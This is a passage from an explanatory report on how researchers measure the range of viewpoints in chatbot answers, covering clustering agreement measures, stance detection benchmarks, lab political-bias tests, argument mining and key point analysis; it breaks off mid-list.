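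If Ruth put a statement under Access or Fairness, we know where Sam put it. If she put it under Health, there is a 2/3 chance that Sam chose Clean air and a 1/3 chance that he chose Safety. The entropy of that split is −(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3), or 0.92 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Health contains half the statements, so the conditional entropy of Sam's division given Ruth's is half of that, 0.46 bits. The conditional entropy of Ruth's division given Sam's is also 0.46 bits, because Sam's Access group mixes two of Ruth's. Variation of information is the sum of the two, 0.92 bits.

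If one coder's groups are all subdivisions of the other's, one of these entropies is zero. Suppose one person sorts the six statements by stance, into {1,2,3} for the ban and {4,5,6} against it, and another sorts them by narrow reason, into {1,2}, {3}, {4,5} and {6}. The entropy of stance given narrow reason is zero, because every statement with the same narrow reason has the same stance. The entropy of narrow reason given stance is above zero, because each stance includes two narrow reasons.

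For a crossed case, suppose Nadia sorts the statements by who is affected: everyone {1,3}, families {2,5} and other people who depend on a car {4,6}. She and Ruth both have three groups, but Ruth groups the asthma statement with clean air, while Nadia groups it with families who would struggle to get in.

| Divisions compared | Number of groups | Rand | Adjusted Rand | Entropy of second given first | Entropy of first given second |
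|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Sam | 3 and 3 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Stance, narrow reason | 2 and 4 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Ruth, Nadia | 3 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The first two rows have the same Rand index and variation of information, but the counts differ in the second row and not in the first. Only the separate entropies show that the coders in the second row disagree purely in granularity.

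Two positive entropies don't prove a conflict, however. Sam splits Ruth's Health group and Ruth splits Sam's Access group, so each draws finer distinctions in a different part of the debate. Neither has a group that includes statements both for and against the ban, so a researcher can detect this by calculating the entropies separately for each side. On each side, one entropy is zero. *Comparing Clusterings* (Meilă, 2005) shows that variation of information for the whole set is the average of its values for such parts, weighted by size. Ruth and Nadia's groupings can't be separated this way. They conflict because Ruth's Health group and Nadia's families group both contain statement 2, but each also contains statements that the other lacks.

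Even then, six statements may be too few to show whether Sam merged fairness with access or read the remark about night cleaners differently from Ruth. If Ruth's Fairness group had a second statement and Sam kept it out of Access, their groups would cross.

Entropy will rarely be exactly zero in real data. If a coder sorts 100 statements into ten equal groups by reason and one group includes a single statement from the wrong side, the entropy of stance given reason is about 0.05 bits, while the entropy of reason given stance is about 2.4 bits. For most purposes, the reason groups still count as nested within the stances. But a low entropy means little if one coder has put almost every statement in its own group, because a group of one fits inside any division.

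For this reason, *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) calls for correcting measures of this kind for chance too. If Ruth and Sam had kept their group sizes but assigned the statements to groups at random, their variation of information would have averaged 1.56 bits. Their actual 0.92 bits is better than chance but far from agreement.

Variation of information also has no fixed maximum. It can grow with the number of statements, so values from datasets of different sizes are hard to compare. Meilă proved that no reasonable measure can have a fixed maximum and also add up consistently both over successive splits and over separate parts of the data.

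### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Do coders find viewpoints in the same parts of the text? | The version of u-alpha that compares units with gaps |
| Do they assign the same stretches of text to each viewpoint? | U-alpha |
| Do they find the same separate claims, including short or overlapping ones? | Gamma |
| Do they put the same statements together more often than chance would? | Adjusted Rand index |
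| Do they group a typical statement with the same others, with less weight on large groups? | B-cubed |
| Is one division a finer version of the other? | The two conditional entropies |

Reporting only how often coders agree on the number of viewpoints answers none of these questions. Krippendorff objected similarly to a 1950 measure that compared how many units two observers had identified, because it did not show what they had counted. If Ruth had sorted the six statements into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, she and Nadia would have agreed perfectly on the count, but no two statements would have been grouped together by both coders, and their adjusted Rand index would have been −0.25.

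Such differences affect pluralism scores even when the counts match. An answer that mentions only cleaner air and fewer crashes covers one of the three viewpoints on Ruth's original list but two on Sam's.

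## What does stance detection count, and what does it miss?

Ruth, Sam and Nadia grouped the same six statements differently because each invented their own groups. Stance detection fixes the groups in advance. A coder or a program receives a text and a target (a person, policy or claim) and decides whether the author is for the target, against it or neither. This makes viewpoints much easier to count, but the count can never go above two or three.

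### The SemEval competition

A well-known early test is SemEval-2016 Task 6, a competition that 19 teams entered. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) describes its dataset of more than 4,000 tweets, each paired with one of five targets, such as Hillary Clinton, atheism or the claim that climate change is a real concern.

At least eight people labelled each tweet. On average, 73.1% of them chose the tweet's most common label. Mohammad and colleagues then set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of people agreed, which raised the average to 81.85%. The competition therefore used only the tweets that people found easier, and nearly one in five labels on those tweets still differed from the majority. Neither percentage is corrected for chance agreement, so they aren't comparable with alpha.

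The organizers scored each program by its average F1 for two labels, "for" and "against". F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 for a label = 2 × correct uses ÷ (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed cases)

This average leaves out the F1 for "neither". *Stance Detection with Bidirectional Conditional Encoding* (2016) points out that programs still need to use the label, because calling a "neither" tweet "for" lowers precision on "for". But the penalty is mild. Suppose 100 statements about the car ban include 40 for it, 34 against it and 26 that are neither. A program labels the first 74 correctly and splits the other 26 evenly between "for" and "against". It gets about a quarter of the statements wrong, yet its F1 is 0.86 for "for" and 0.84 for "against", an average of 0.85. Including "neither", which has an F1 of 0 here, would lower the average to 0.57.

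*Your Stance is Exposed!* (2019) reports that a program trained without the "neither" label scored 70.03 out of 100 on the competition's data, higher than the competition winner's 67.8. About 74% of the training tweets took a side, according to *MITRE at SemEval-2016 Task 6* (2016), so always picking a side was a reasonable strategy. In a pluralism test, a program like this could find opposing views in an answer that contains only one side and some background.

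### How accurate are current models?

The most recent comparison, *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026), tested models on two datasets, giving them definitions of the labels but no examples. VAST has 3,006 English test items on hundreds of targets, and ZS-CSD has 2,584 from Chinese conversations. The scores are F1 averaged over all three labels, so they can't be compared with the SemEval results.

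| Model | VAST | ZS-CSD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on each dataset | 79.9 | 60.9 |

The 2025 paper that introduced ZS-CSD reported a best score of 43.8, so progress on conversations has been fast. On VAST, a small, specially trained model still did slightly better than GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, and both companies have since released stronger models, so the best scores today are probably higher. Li and colleagues give no figure for human agreement on either dataset, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining error comes from the models.

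The kind of error matters for pluralism scores. GPT-5.6 got about 655 of the Chinese items wrong, but it confused "for" with "against" in only 35 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 101 of its about 710 errors. The rest of the errors involved "neither", so these models mostly differ from the human labels on whether someone has taken a side.

People often imply a stance without stating it. Mohammad and colleagues cite a tweet from the 2016 campaign that called Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate. It doesn't mention Donald Trump, but its author is probably against him. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, rated texts on seven features that make a stance harder to detect, including sarcasm, missing context and whether the text names the target. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SemEval tweets fell from 86% for fairly direct tweets to 38% for the most indirect, which it usually labelled "neither".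 Niu and Zhang then tried 15 remedies, such as retrieving background information and having several models debate. Most of these only traded one error for another. Prompts that encouraged inference made the model report stances that weren't there, and prompts that urged caution made it miss more. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the 38% is weak evidence about current models, but the trade-off could well remain.

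Chatbots also report other people's stances, as in "Shopkeepers say the ban would ruin them." Under the SemEval instructions, annotators had to label a tweet "against" even if it only echoed someone else's opposition. That rule suits a test of which viewpoints an answer contains, but it would be wrong for a test of which side the model itself favours.

### The label depends on the target

A text has a stance only in relation to a named target. Mohammad and colleagues note that a tweet in favour of legalizing abortion counts as "against" if the target is the pro-life movement. Here is how a coder might label six statements about the city centre for two related targets.

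| Statement | Closing the centre to private cars | Reducing traffic in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| "Close it. The air is filthy." | For | For |
| "Charge drivers to come in instead of banning them." | Against | For |
| "A ban would only push the queues onto the ring road." | Against | Neither |
| "Shops can't survive without customers who drive." | Against | Against |
| "More people should take the tram." | Neither | For |
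| "Nobody has counted the cars that come in." | Neither | Neither |

With the first target, one statement is for and three are against. With the second, three are for and one is against. Switching the target changes half the labels even though the opinions stay the same.

Reversing a target affects the result less than replacing it with a related one. If the target were "keeping the centre open to cars", every "for" would become "against" and vice versa, but a test of whether an answer includes both sides would give the same result. However, an answer that contains only the first two statements includes both sides on closing the centre but only one side on reducing traffic. A developer could therefore make a one-sided answer count as balanced by choosing the target after seeing the answer.

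Longer targets also seem harder for models. GPT-5.6 scored 78.0 on the Chinese conversations when the target was a noun phrase and 70.7 when it was a full claim. Li and colleagues suggest that negations and conditions in the claims may explain the drop.

### What "neither" contains

The SemEval annotators could originally mark a tweet's author as neutral or say that the tweet gave no clue about the author's stance. They chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of tweets, so Mohammad and colleagues merged the two options. This did little harm with tweets, whose authors rarely try to be balanced, but chatbots often do try. A coder who has to label each chatbot answer as a whole might give the same label, "neither", to Answer B, which made one claim for the car ban and three against it, a refusal to discuss local politics, a history of the tram network, and a proposal to close the centre only on Sundays.

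The meaning of "neither" also varies between datasets. Niu and Zhang found that the most indirect SemEval tweets often had an implied stance, which a model that answered "neither" was usually missing. In VAST, many equally indirect texts didn't support a stance label, so "neither" was right. A program that answers "neither" to indirect texts can therefore look cautious on SemEval and accurate on VAST.

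*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, then classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the issue as worded. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, while Grok's deviated on migration, crime and gender. These results are good evidence of which way the models lean, but a count of neutral texts doesn't separate essays that argue both cases from essays that avoid them.

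### From stance labels to a both-sides score

The simplest way to turn stances into a pluralism score is to label the stance of each claim in an answer and divide the number of sides present by two. Answer A, with five claims for the ban and none against, scores 0.50. Answer B, which has claims on both sides, scores 1. When the reference set was five reasons instead of two sides, A scored 0.40 and B scored 0.80.

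Researchers can also label whole answers if they include a label for "both". In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) did this for 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics. They collected five answers per question from each of several versions of Llama 2, an early open model, and had GPT-4 label each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model, which had learned only to continue text, mostly gave "yes" or "no" answers. The version trained to be a helpful assistant gave many more "both" answers, and its five answers to a question were more alike. Lake and colleagues concluded that this training reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism.

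The first half of that conclusion is safer than the second. A "both" label shows that an answer contains two viewpoints, but not that it contains every reasonable one. Some of the questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, don't have two reasonable answers. The assistant's answers also averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the others, so they had far more room for a second viewpoint.

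The length allowed for each answer affects the count a lot. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions, limited answers to 30 words, and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning ones. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, relaxed the Post's conditions step by step.

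| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's writing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also no questions with a fringe side | 15.8% | 0% |

For the last row, the replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The 30% cut-off is arbitrary, but some rule like it is unavoidable, because a both-sides score makes sense only when both sides deserve a place in the answer.

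The replication's judge model gave the same label as the Post in 178 of 180 cases, but a "both" label doesn't show whether an answer favours one side. When judge models checked for such a preference, they detected at least some leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers under the most lenient conditions, although 81.1% of those answers contained both sides.

### The laboratories' own tests

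OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. Both tests check for missing viewpoints, but neither produces a simple count of sides.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A judge model grades every answer for five kinds of bias. The one relevant to counting viewpoints is "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasizing one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side. The other four are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and refusing without good reason. Each answer gets an overall severity score from 0 to 1, and even OpenAI's reference answers scored above 0. An answer that omits one side could get the same score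 as one that gives both sides but adds an opinion.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political positions. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with a Claude model as judge. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether the model responds to both prompts with similar depth and quality. A model could write an excellent one-sided essay for the car ban and an equally good one against it, and get full marks, although each reader would see only one side. A separate measure, "opposing perspectives", checks whether an answer acknowledges other viewpoints, and this is the closest to what Lake and colleagues counted. (The third measure is refusals.)

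Even-handedness and the rate of giving opposing perspectives can change independently. Claude Sonnet 5 scored within about one percentage point of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on even-handedness, but gave opposing perspectives nearly twice as often. News coverage has mostly reported even-handedness. Fortune (2025), for example, listed scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66% for Llama 4.

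Anthropic still runs its test on new models. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gives a score of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slight improvement over Opus 5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the company was giving scores of 99% for its newest models by October. If so, the test has little room left to distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a successor to its test. Both companies chose their own definitions of political bias, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that there is no agreed definition.

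### When are two sides enough?

The best argument for counting only two sides is that people and programs can do it fairly consistently, at least when an answer states its arguments openly. The near-perfect match with the Post's labels is a good sign, but it comes from short answers, and in the SemEval tweets agreement drops quickly when writers only hint at their position. A both-sides test also needs no list of reasons, so nobody has to decide whether night cleaners belong under Access or Fairness, and splitting "cleaner air" into soot and fumes doesn't raise the score. The test still catches the most serious failure, an answer that leaves out one side altogether.

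However, the score stops rising once an answer has one claim on each side. "Some people want cleaner air, but shops would lose customers" scores 1, as does an answer with all ten claims from the original table. If every chatbot left the shift workers out of every answer, a both-sides score wouldn't show it. The score also wouldn't show that answers left out a congestion charge or a Sunday closure, since people who want those don't simply support or oppose the ban. On the gun-control question with six viewpoints, an answer with one viewpoint from each side would score 1 for sides but have a coverage of 0.33.

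That gap may be large. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covered only 35% to 41% of the viewpoints on average. In the replication, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in all of them. The models and questions differed, so the size of the gap isn't reliable, but its direction is expected.

Counting only two sides is probably enough for a referendum with two options, if the question is whether voters get a case for each. It is also enough for screening thousands of answers for one-sidedness, or for checking whether a new version of a model leans more than the last one, as long as the target, prompts and length limit stay the same. It is not enough for a council still deciding what to propose, which needs to hear about exemptions and charges as well as a yes or a no. The count would also be a poor training goal on its own, since a model could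 get a perfect score by adding one stock sentence for the other side.

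## How do argument-mining systems group reasons?

An answer can get full marks on a both-sides test without mentioning the shift workers. Catching that omission requires a list of reasons. If a city receives 5,000 comments on the car ban, compiling that list by hand is slow. Argument mining is a branch of language technology that automates this work. Its programs find the arguments in a large collection of texts and group those that make the same point.

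### The usual pipeline

Most systems work in about five steps.

1. Find the sentences that contain an argument. "The fumes make my son cough" is one, and "I've lived here for 20 years" probably isn't.
2. Turn each sentence into an embedding (a list of numbers).
3. Score how similar each pair of sentences is. The simplest score is the cosine between their embeddings. A model trained on pairs that people have labelled can instead read both sentences together and score them directly, which makes step 2 unnecessary.
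4. Cluster the sentences, so that similar ones end up in the same group.
5. Name each cluster, either with a typical sentence from it or with a new one that a language model writes.

Mistakes in the early steps affect all the later ones. Reimers, Schiller and colleagues (2019), in *Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings*, tested programs on the first step, labelling sentences as for, against or no argument, using topics the programs had not seen in training. The best program had an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.81 for people. When they collected pairs of supposed arguments from an argument search engine, 16% of the pairs included something irrelevant or otherwise invalid. If several such sentences form a cluster, the reference set wrongly includes that cluster as a viewpoint.

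### What sets the number of groups?

Three clustering algorithms are common, and a different setting controls the number of groups in each.

Agglomerative clustering starts with every sentence in its own group. It merges the two most similar groups, recalculates the similarities, and repeats until no two groups are more similar than a chosen threshold. A high threshold leaves many small groups.

The result also depends on how the program measures the similarity of two groups. In the earlier chain of statements A to D, which ran from "Cars should be kept out" to "Drivers should be able to come in whenever they like", neighbours had a cosine of 0.91. Single linkage uses the most similar pair between two groups, so a threshold of 0.9 puts all four statements in one group. Average linkage, which Reimers and colleagues used, takes the mean over all pairs between the groups. If the program merges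 A and B first, C's similarity to that group is the mean of 0.64 and 0.91, or 0.77. C's similarity to D is higher, at 0.91, so C joins D instead. The two groups would merge only if the threshold were about 0.61 or lower.

In k-means, the researcher first chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each sentence to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its sentences, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. If k is 5, the program returns five groups whether people gave three reasons or thirty.

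HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, looks for regions where many embeddings lie close together, separated by emptier space. The researcher chooses the smallest number of sentences that can form a group, but not the number of groups. The algorithm labels sentences outside the dense regions as noise and leaves them out of the groups.

| Algorithm | Setting that controls the number of groups | What usually happens to a reason that only two people give |
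|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | Similarity threshold | It can stay as a small group |
| k-means | The number itself, k | It joins the nearest larger group |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum group size | The program discards it as noise if the minimum is three or more |

None of these settings corresponds to a rule such as "same side, same reason", so researchers tend to choose the value that best reproduces groups made by people. They can do this only if such groups already exist.

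A similarity threshold that works for one kind of text can fail for another. In *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020) used a threshold of 0.856 for arguments about public questions. On product reviews, that threshold put about 90% of the comments on most topics into a single group. They raised it to 0.999 after looking at the results of a few attempts.

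### Early datasets

In *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog*, Misra, Ecker and Walker (2017) built a dataset from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Annotators rated 6,000 pairs of sentences from 0 (different topics) to 5 (completely equivalent). They judged whether both sentences concerned the same facet, a specific recurring issue such as whether the death penalty deters crime. Two arguments that took opposite sides on deterrence still got a 3. *Using Summarization to Discover Argument Facets in Online Ideological Dialog* (2017), which uses the same scale, compares such arguments to antonyms, because arguments can contradict each other only if they share a facet, just as words can be opposites only if their meanings are related.

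The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and the best program's predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.63. The real gap is larger, because the program was predicting the average of three human ratings, which is less noisy than one person's rating. The program also rated some near-paraphrases too low. It gave 2.90 to a pair of sentences that both said execution costs more than life in prison, while people gave the pair 4.33.

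Misra and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a finite list of facets for a topic, partly because new ones appear. They suggested, for example, that people had come to see gay marriage as a civil rights issue only in the previous ten years. A reference set for an ongoing debate can go out of date for the same reason.

Reimers and colleagues asked crowd workers whether 3,595 pairs of arguments on 28 topics had no, some or high similarity, and told them to ignore which side each argument took. Six experts rating a sample of the pairs reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.43, or 0.47 when choosing "some" versus "high" counted as half a disagreement. Ready-made embeddings had an F1 of at most 0.66 at separating similar from dissimilar pairs, compared with 0.74 for a model trained on other topics and 0.78 for people.

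Clustering removed most of that difference and lowered both scores. When the researchers clustered the sentences using human ratings, the human F1 fell to 0.71, about the same as the best program's. Each sentence had to go in one group, but some sentences gave two reasons. In 22% of the cases the researchers checked, a sentence matched two others that didn't match each other.

*Seeing Things from a Different Angle* (Chen, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) presents PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of 907 disputed claims and 11,164 "perspectives", which are short statements for or against the claims. The dataset groups statements that make the same point about a claim, with an average of 2.3 statements per group. Equivalence depends on the claim, so two statements can make the same point in one debate but not in another.

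About 40% of the statements are paraphrases that crowd workers wrote on request and other workers checked. Many of the groups therefore test whether a program can recognize a rewording, which is easier than recognizing that two people made the same point independently. One expert then checked all the groups, so they reflect one person's judgment of which differences matter. People did far better than 2019 programs on several of the dataset's tasks.

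Ajjour, Alshomary and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Frames in Argumentation*, worked with much broader groups. They define a frame as a set of arguments that share an aspect, such as economics, even if their topics differ. "Shops would lose customers" and "Cafés would gain customers" would both belong to the economics frame. They collected 12,326 arguments from Debatepedia, a website where contributors had already sorted arguments under headings, and used 1,623 of these headings as frames. Their program, which removed the words specific to each topic and then grouped the arguments with k-means, had an F1 of only 0.28.

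People also have trouble assigning frames consistently. Ajjour and colleagues cite an earlier study in which coders applied 15 general frames to news articles, with agreement (alpha) between 0.08 and 0.23. A short universal list would miss many of the distinctions that Debatepedia contributors made, since 80% of the headings appeared in only one debate.

### Key point analysis

Key point analysis reverses the usual order by starting with a list of short statements, called key points, and then matching each argument to the list. The number of arguments matched to a key point shows how common it is, so the list could serve as a reference set, with the match counts as the weights for weighted coverage.

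For *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues had a professional debater write up to seven key points for each side of 28 topics, without seeing the arguments. Eight annotators then read each argument and marked all the key points it matched, or "none". An argument counted as matched if at least 60% of the annotators chose the same key point. On whether to ban homeschooling, for example, 61 arguments matched the point that ordinary schools develop social skills, and 20 matched the point that parents aren't qualified to teach.

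The debater's lists covered 72.5% of the arguments. Another 4.7% clearly matched nothing on the lists, and annotators disagreed about the remaining 22.8%. One of these disputed arguments was that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views keep their children from hearing alternatives. Some annotators matched it to "Homeschools cannot be regulated" and others to "Parents are not qualified as teachers". Unclear boundaries between reasons were therefore a more common problem than missing reasons.

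Fleiss' kappa for the matching was 0.44, although the annotators identified an argument's side 98% of the time. The follow-up study by Bar-Haim and colleagues found a similar gap on arguments about public questions, with a kappa of 0.86 for the side and 0.34 for the match. Using more annotators improves agreement. The majority votes of two separate panels of seven agreed with a kappa of 0.63.

The follow-up also automated the writing of key points:

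1. The program selects short, well-written sentences from the comments as candidates.
2. It matches each comment to the most similar candidate, if the score is above a threshold.
3. It ranks the candidates by their number of matches.
4. It removes any candidate that is too similar to a higher-ranked one, and matches the comments again.

With up to ten key points per side, 79.2% of the program's matches were correct when it had to match every argument. That rose to 91.5% when it could skip the 40% of arguments it was least sure about, but skipping them may remove the more unusual arguments.

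Arguments matched the automatic lists about as well as they matched lists by an expert (69.6% and 70.8% of matches were correct, with seven key points each). But only 10 of the 70 automatic key points were essentially the same as one of the expert's. Another 32 were related, and 28 were only remotely connected or unrelated. The expert's points also tended to be more abstract. A chatbot's answer could therefore cover much more of one list than of another, even if both lists fit the same arguments equally well.

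The reported shares can also be wrong, because the program matches some comments to the wrong point. In a survey of residents in Austin, Texas, it matched 8% of comments to the point that the city needs better public transport, and 90% of those matches were correct. Accuracy can be lower for other points. Bar-Haim and colleagues give the example of a point that matches 10% of comments but has a real share of 5%, because half the matches are wrong. They reasonably say that the point is still important, but weighted coverage would give it twice the weight it should have.

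### Measuring coverage and redundancy

Researchers usually evaluate a generated list by comparing it with a reference list. Khosravani, Huang and Trabelsi showed in *Enhancing Argument Summarization* (2024) that ROUGE scores, a standard measure of word overlap for summaries, didn't separate better key points from worse ones. They proposed measuring coverage of the reference list instead.

Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people and a judge model estimate coverage in a similar way, and added a measure of repetition:

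redundancy = 1 − (distinct points in the generated list ÷ all points in the generated list)

Partial matches count as half. In their example on compulsory vaccination, the reference list has four objections and a generated list of five points covers three of them, so coverage is 0.75. Two of the five points are the same claim, that vaccines have harmful effects, and another partly overlaps with a point about free choice. That leaves 3.5 distinct points, so redundancy is 1 − 3.5/5, or 0.30.

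Four annotators scored generated lists, and their scores correlated with each other at an average of 0.70 for coverage and 0.72 for redundancy. The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, correlated with their average scores at up to 0.77 for coverage and 0.85 for redundancy. The best version of Khosravani and colleagues' measure reached 0.54 for coverage. These correlations show that the judge tends to rank lists as people do, but the judge could still consistently score them too high.

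Altemeyer and colleagues then used this judge to compare systems on a combined score that weighted coverage twice as heavily as low redundancy. In the best system, the open model Qwen3-32B read all the arguments on one side and wrote four to eight key points, and a matching program then removed duplicates. This system scored 0.925 on the dataset from the key point studies, compared with 0.848 for Bar-Haim and colleagues' original method. A system that clustered the arguments first and used the same model only to name the clusters scored 0.853. That suggests clustering was the weak step, but the two Qwen systems scored almost the same on a second dataset of forum posts (0.900 and 0.898).

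Two features of this evaluation make it less useful for pluralism tests. Altemeyer and colleagues removed every argument that didn't match exactly one reference point, so the test excluded arguments that the reference list had missed. Their measures also don't penalize invented reasons. If a system added an invented reason to a list of reasons against the car ban, coverage would stay the same and redundancy would fall, so a researcher would also need to measure precision.

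### Are the reference lists any good?

In August 2026, Shi and Cocarascu argued in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* that the standard reference lists are poor. They think key point analysis should recover the structure of a debate, meaning which arguments belong together, the main point of each group and how large the group is. The older datasets can't test this well, because annotators matched arguments one at a time to key points that already existed.

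When annotators checked ArgKP21, an extended version of the first key point dataset, they confirmed only 68.3% of the arguments listed under a key point as sharing its reasoning. They judged that 52.5% of the key points were enough to express all the distinct ideas on the lists. For one topic, they also checked the arguments marked as matching no key point and confirmed only 33.6% of them, because most of the others fit an existing one.

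The same annotators evaluated groups made by Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025 that worked from written instructions and had no training on the dataset. They confirmed 85.7% of its assignments and found 95.2% of its key points distinct. The usual tests give full marks for reproducing the reference lists exactly, so Qwen3-235B's output would have lost marks wherever it differed from them, even though it appears to be better.

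The redundancy figure depends, however, on how finely the points are divided. One list in favour of compulsory child vaccination had five points: vaccines are effective, save lives, protect other people, stop disease spreading, and spare children from preventable illness. An annotator reduced these to two, "saves lives" and "children should not suffer". Someone who wanted to know whether a chatbot mentions duties to others would want to keep "protect others" as a separate point. Each topic in the test of groupings also had only one annotator, so there is no way to tell how far another person would have agreed.

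Shi and Cocarascu also produced a new benchmark, ArgKP-X, which has 15 samples of 32 to 48 arguments each. Qwen3-235B drafted the groups and people corrected them. Annotators who didn't know which version was which preferred the new groups to the old ones in all 15 cases. But the model was told to write about three to five key points per side, or more if necessary, and the finished lists average 4.2 for and 4.1 against. The suggested range probably had a large effect on the number of key points, like the choice of k in k-means.

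The key points also depend on which arguments are sampled. Two samples of arguments about regulating social media shared some themes, such as freedom of expression, but one also produced key points about the platforms' influence on society and their accountability, while the other produced points about crime and personal data. A reference set built from either sample alone would have missed some of the reasons people gave in that debate.

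### Typical failures

Some systems group arguments by topic and ignore position. The annotators for both Misra and Reimers were supposed to overlook which side an argument took, so a program that learns from their labels should group "Shops would lose customers" with "Shops would gain customers". That grouping is correct for their purpose but over-merges when the goal is to count viewpoints. Researchers can prevent this by separating the two sides before clustering, as in key point analysis, but then every error in stance detection puts an argument in the wrong list.

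Programs also group opposite claims by mistake, because the claims share most of their words. In product reviews, the most common error in Bar-Haim and colleagues' follow-up was matching a comment to a key point with the opposite opinion. The program had been trained only on pairs that took the same side, so it had no training in telling opposite opinions apart. Programs can also miss smaller differences between statements that share words. In the first key point study, a program gave a high score to a pair of statements about women in combat, although the condition for letting women fight was being strong enough in one statement and wanting to fight in the other.

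A chain of similar statements can put a whole side of a debate into one group, or even merge the two sides. Compromises make this more likely. In the car-ban debate, proposals for exemptions, charges or a Sunday closure can link statements that call for no cars to statements that call for no restrictions. Average linkage makes such chains less likely than single linkage, but a threshold that is too low can still produce one enormous group, as it did with the product reviews.

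The loss of rare arguments is probably the failure that matters most for pluralism tests. Bar-Haim and colleagues' first study dropped every key point with fewer than three matching arguments, which removed 135 of the debater's 378 key points. This was reasonable for training a matching program, but a reference set made the same way would favour chatbots that repeat common reasons. Altemeyer and colleagues set the minimum group size to three in both of their clustering systems. One system then put each leftover argument into the nearest group, which inflated the share of a reason the argument's author hadn't given.

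Language models that group arguments from written instructions seem to produce fewer groups with mixed reasoning and fewer lists with duplicates. The evidence comes from Shi and Cocarascu, who compared the models' groups with human reference labels and not with clusters of embeddings, so it doesn't show how much better the models are than the older algorithms. They instructed the model to split any group whose arguments didn't all share the same reasoning. This should also help prevent chains, but they didn't test that separately. They also didn't test whether the model can keep opposite claims apart, because every argument was already labeled with its side.

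This method still has trouble with rare arguments. When Shi and Cocarascu built ArgKP-X, they told the model to leave out any argument that expressed an isolated idea rather than a recurring pattern. Researchers could instead tell the model to list every isolated idea as a separate viewpoint, but then each sentence it misread could add a false viewpoint.

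## How do pluralism benchmarks decide which viewpoints exist?

A benchmark needs a reference set of viewpoints for each question, and researchers have built these sets in four main ways. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which proposes a method for broadening chatbot answers, scores the answers against a fixed list of values. Poole-Dayan and colleagues group people by how they vote on one another's opinions. Mundada and colleagues group claims from Reddit discussions, and Majer and colleagues group book reviews by their mixture of themes.

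| Test | What counts as one viewpoint | Whose opinions enter | How the test decides that a model covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Modular Pluralism* | A value that bears on the situation | Nobody's directly, because the list is ready-made | A program looks for a sentence that entails the value's explanation |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues (OvertonBench) | A group of people who vote alike | About 60 US adults per question | The people in the group rate the answer |
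| Mundada and colleagues (PluralEval) | A cluster of similar claims | People who comment in three Reddit communities | A judge model compares the answer with a summary of the cluster |
| Majer and colleagues | A group of reviews with a similar mixture of themes | Reviewers on the website Goodreads | A program assigns the model's reviews to the groups |

### A fixed list of values

The list in *Modular Pluralism* comes from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that pairs situations with the values that bear on them. One situation is taking down the message board 4chan, and one of its values is free speech. Each value has a short explanation of how it relates to the situation. The test then works as follows:

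1. A model comments on the situation.
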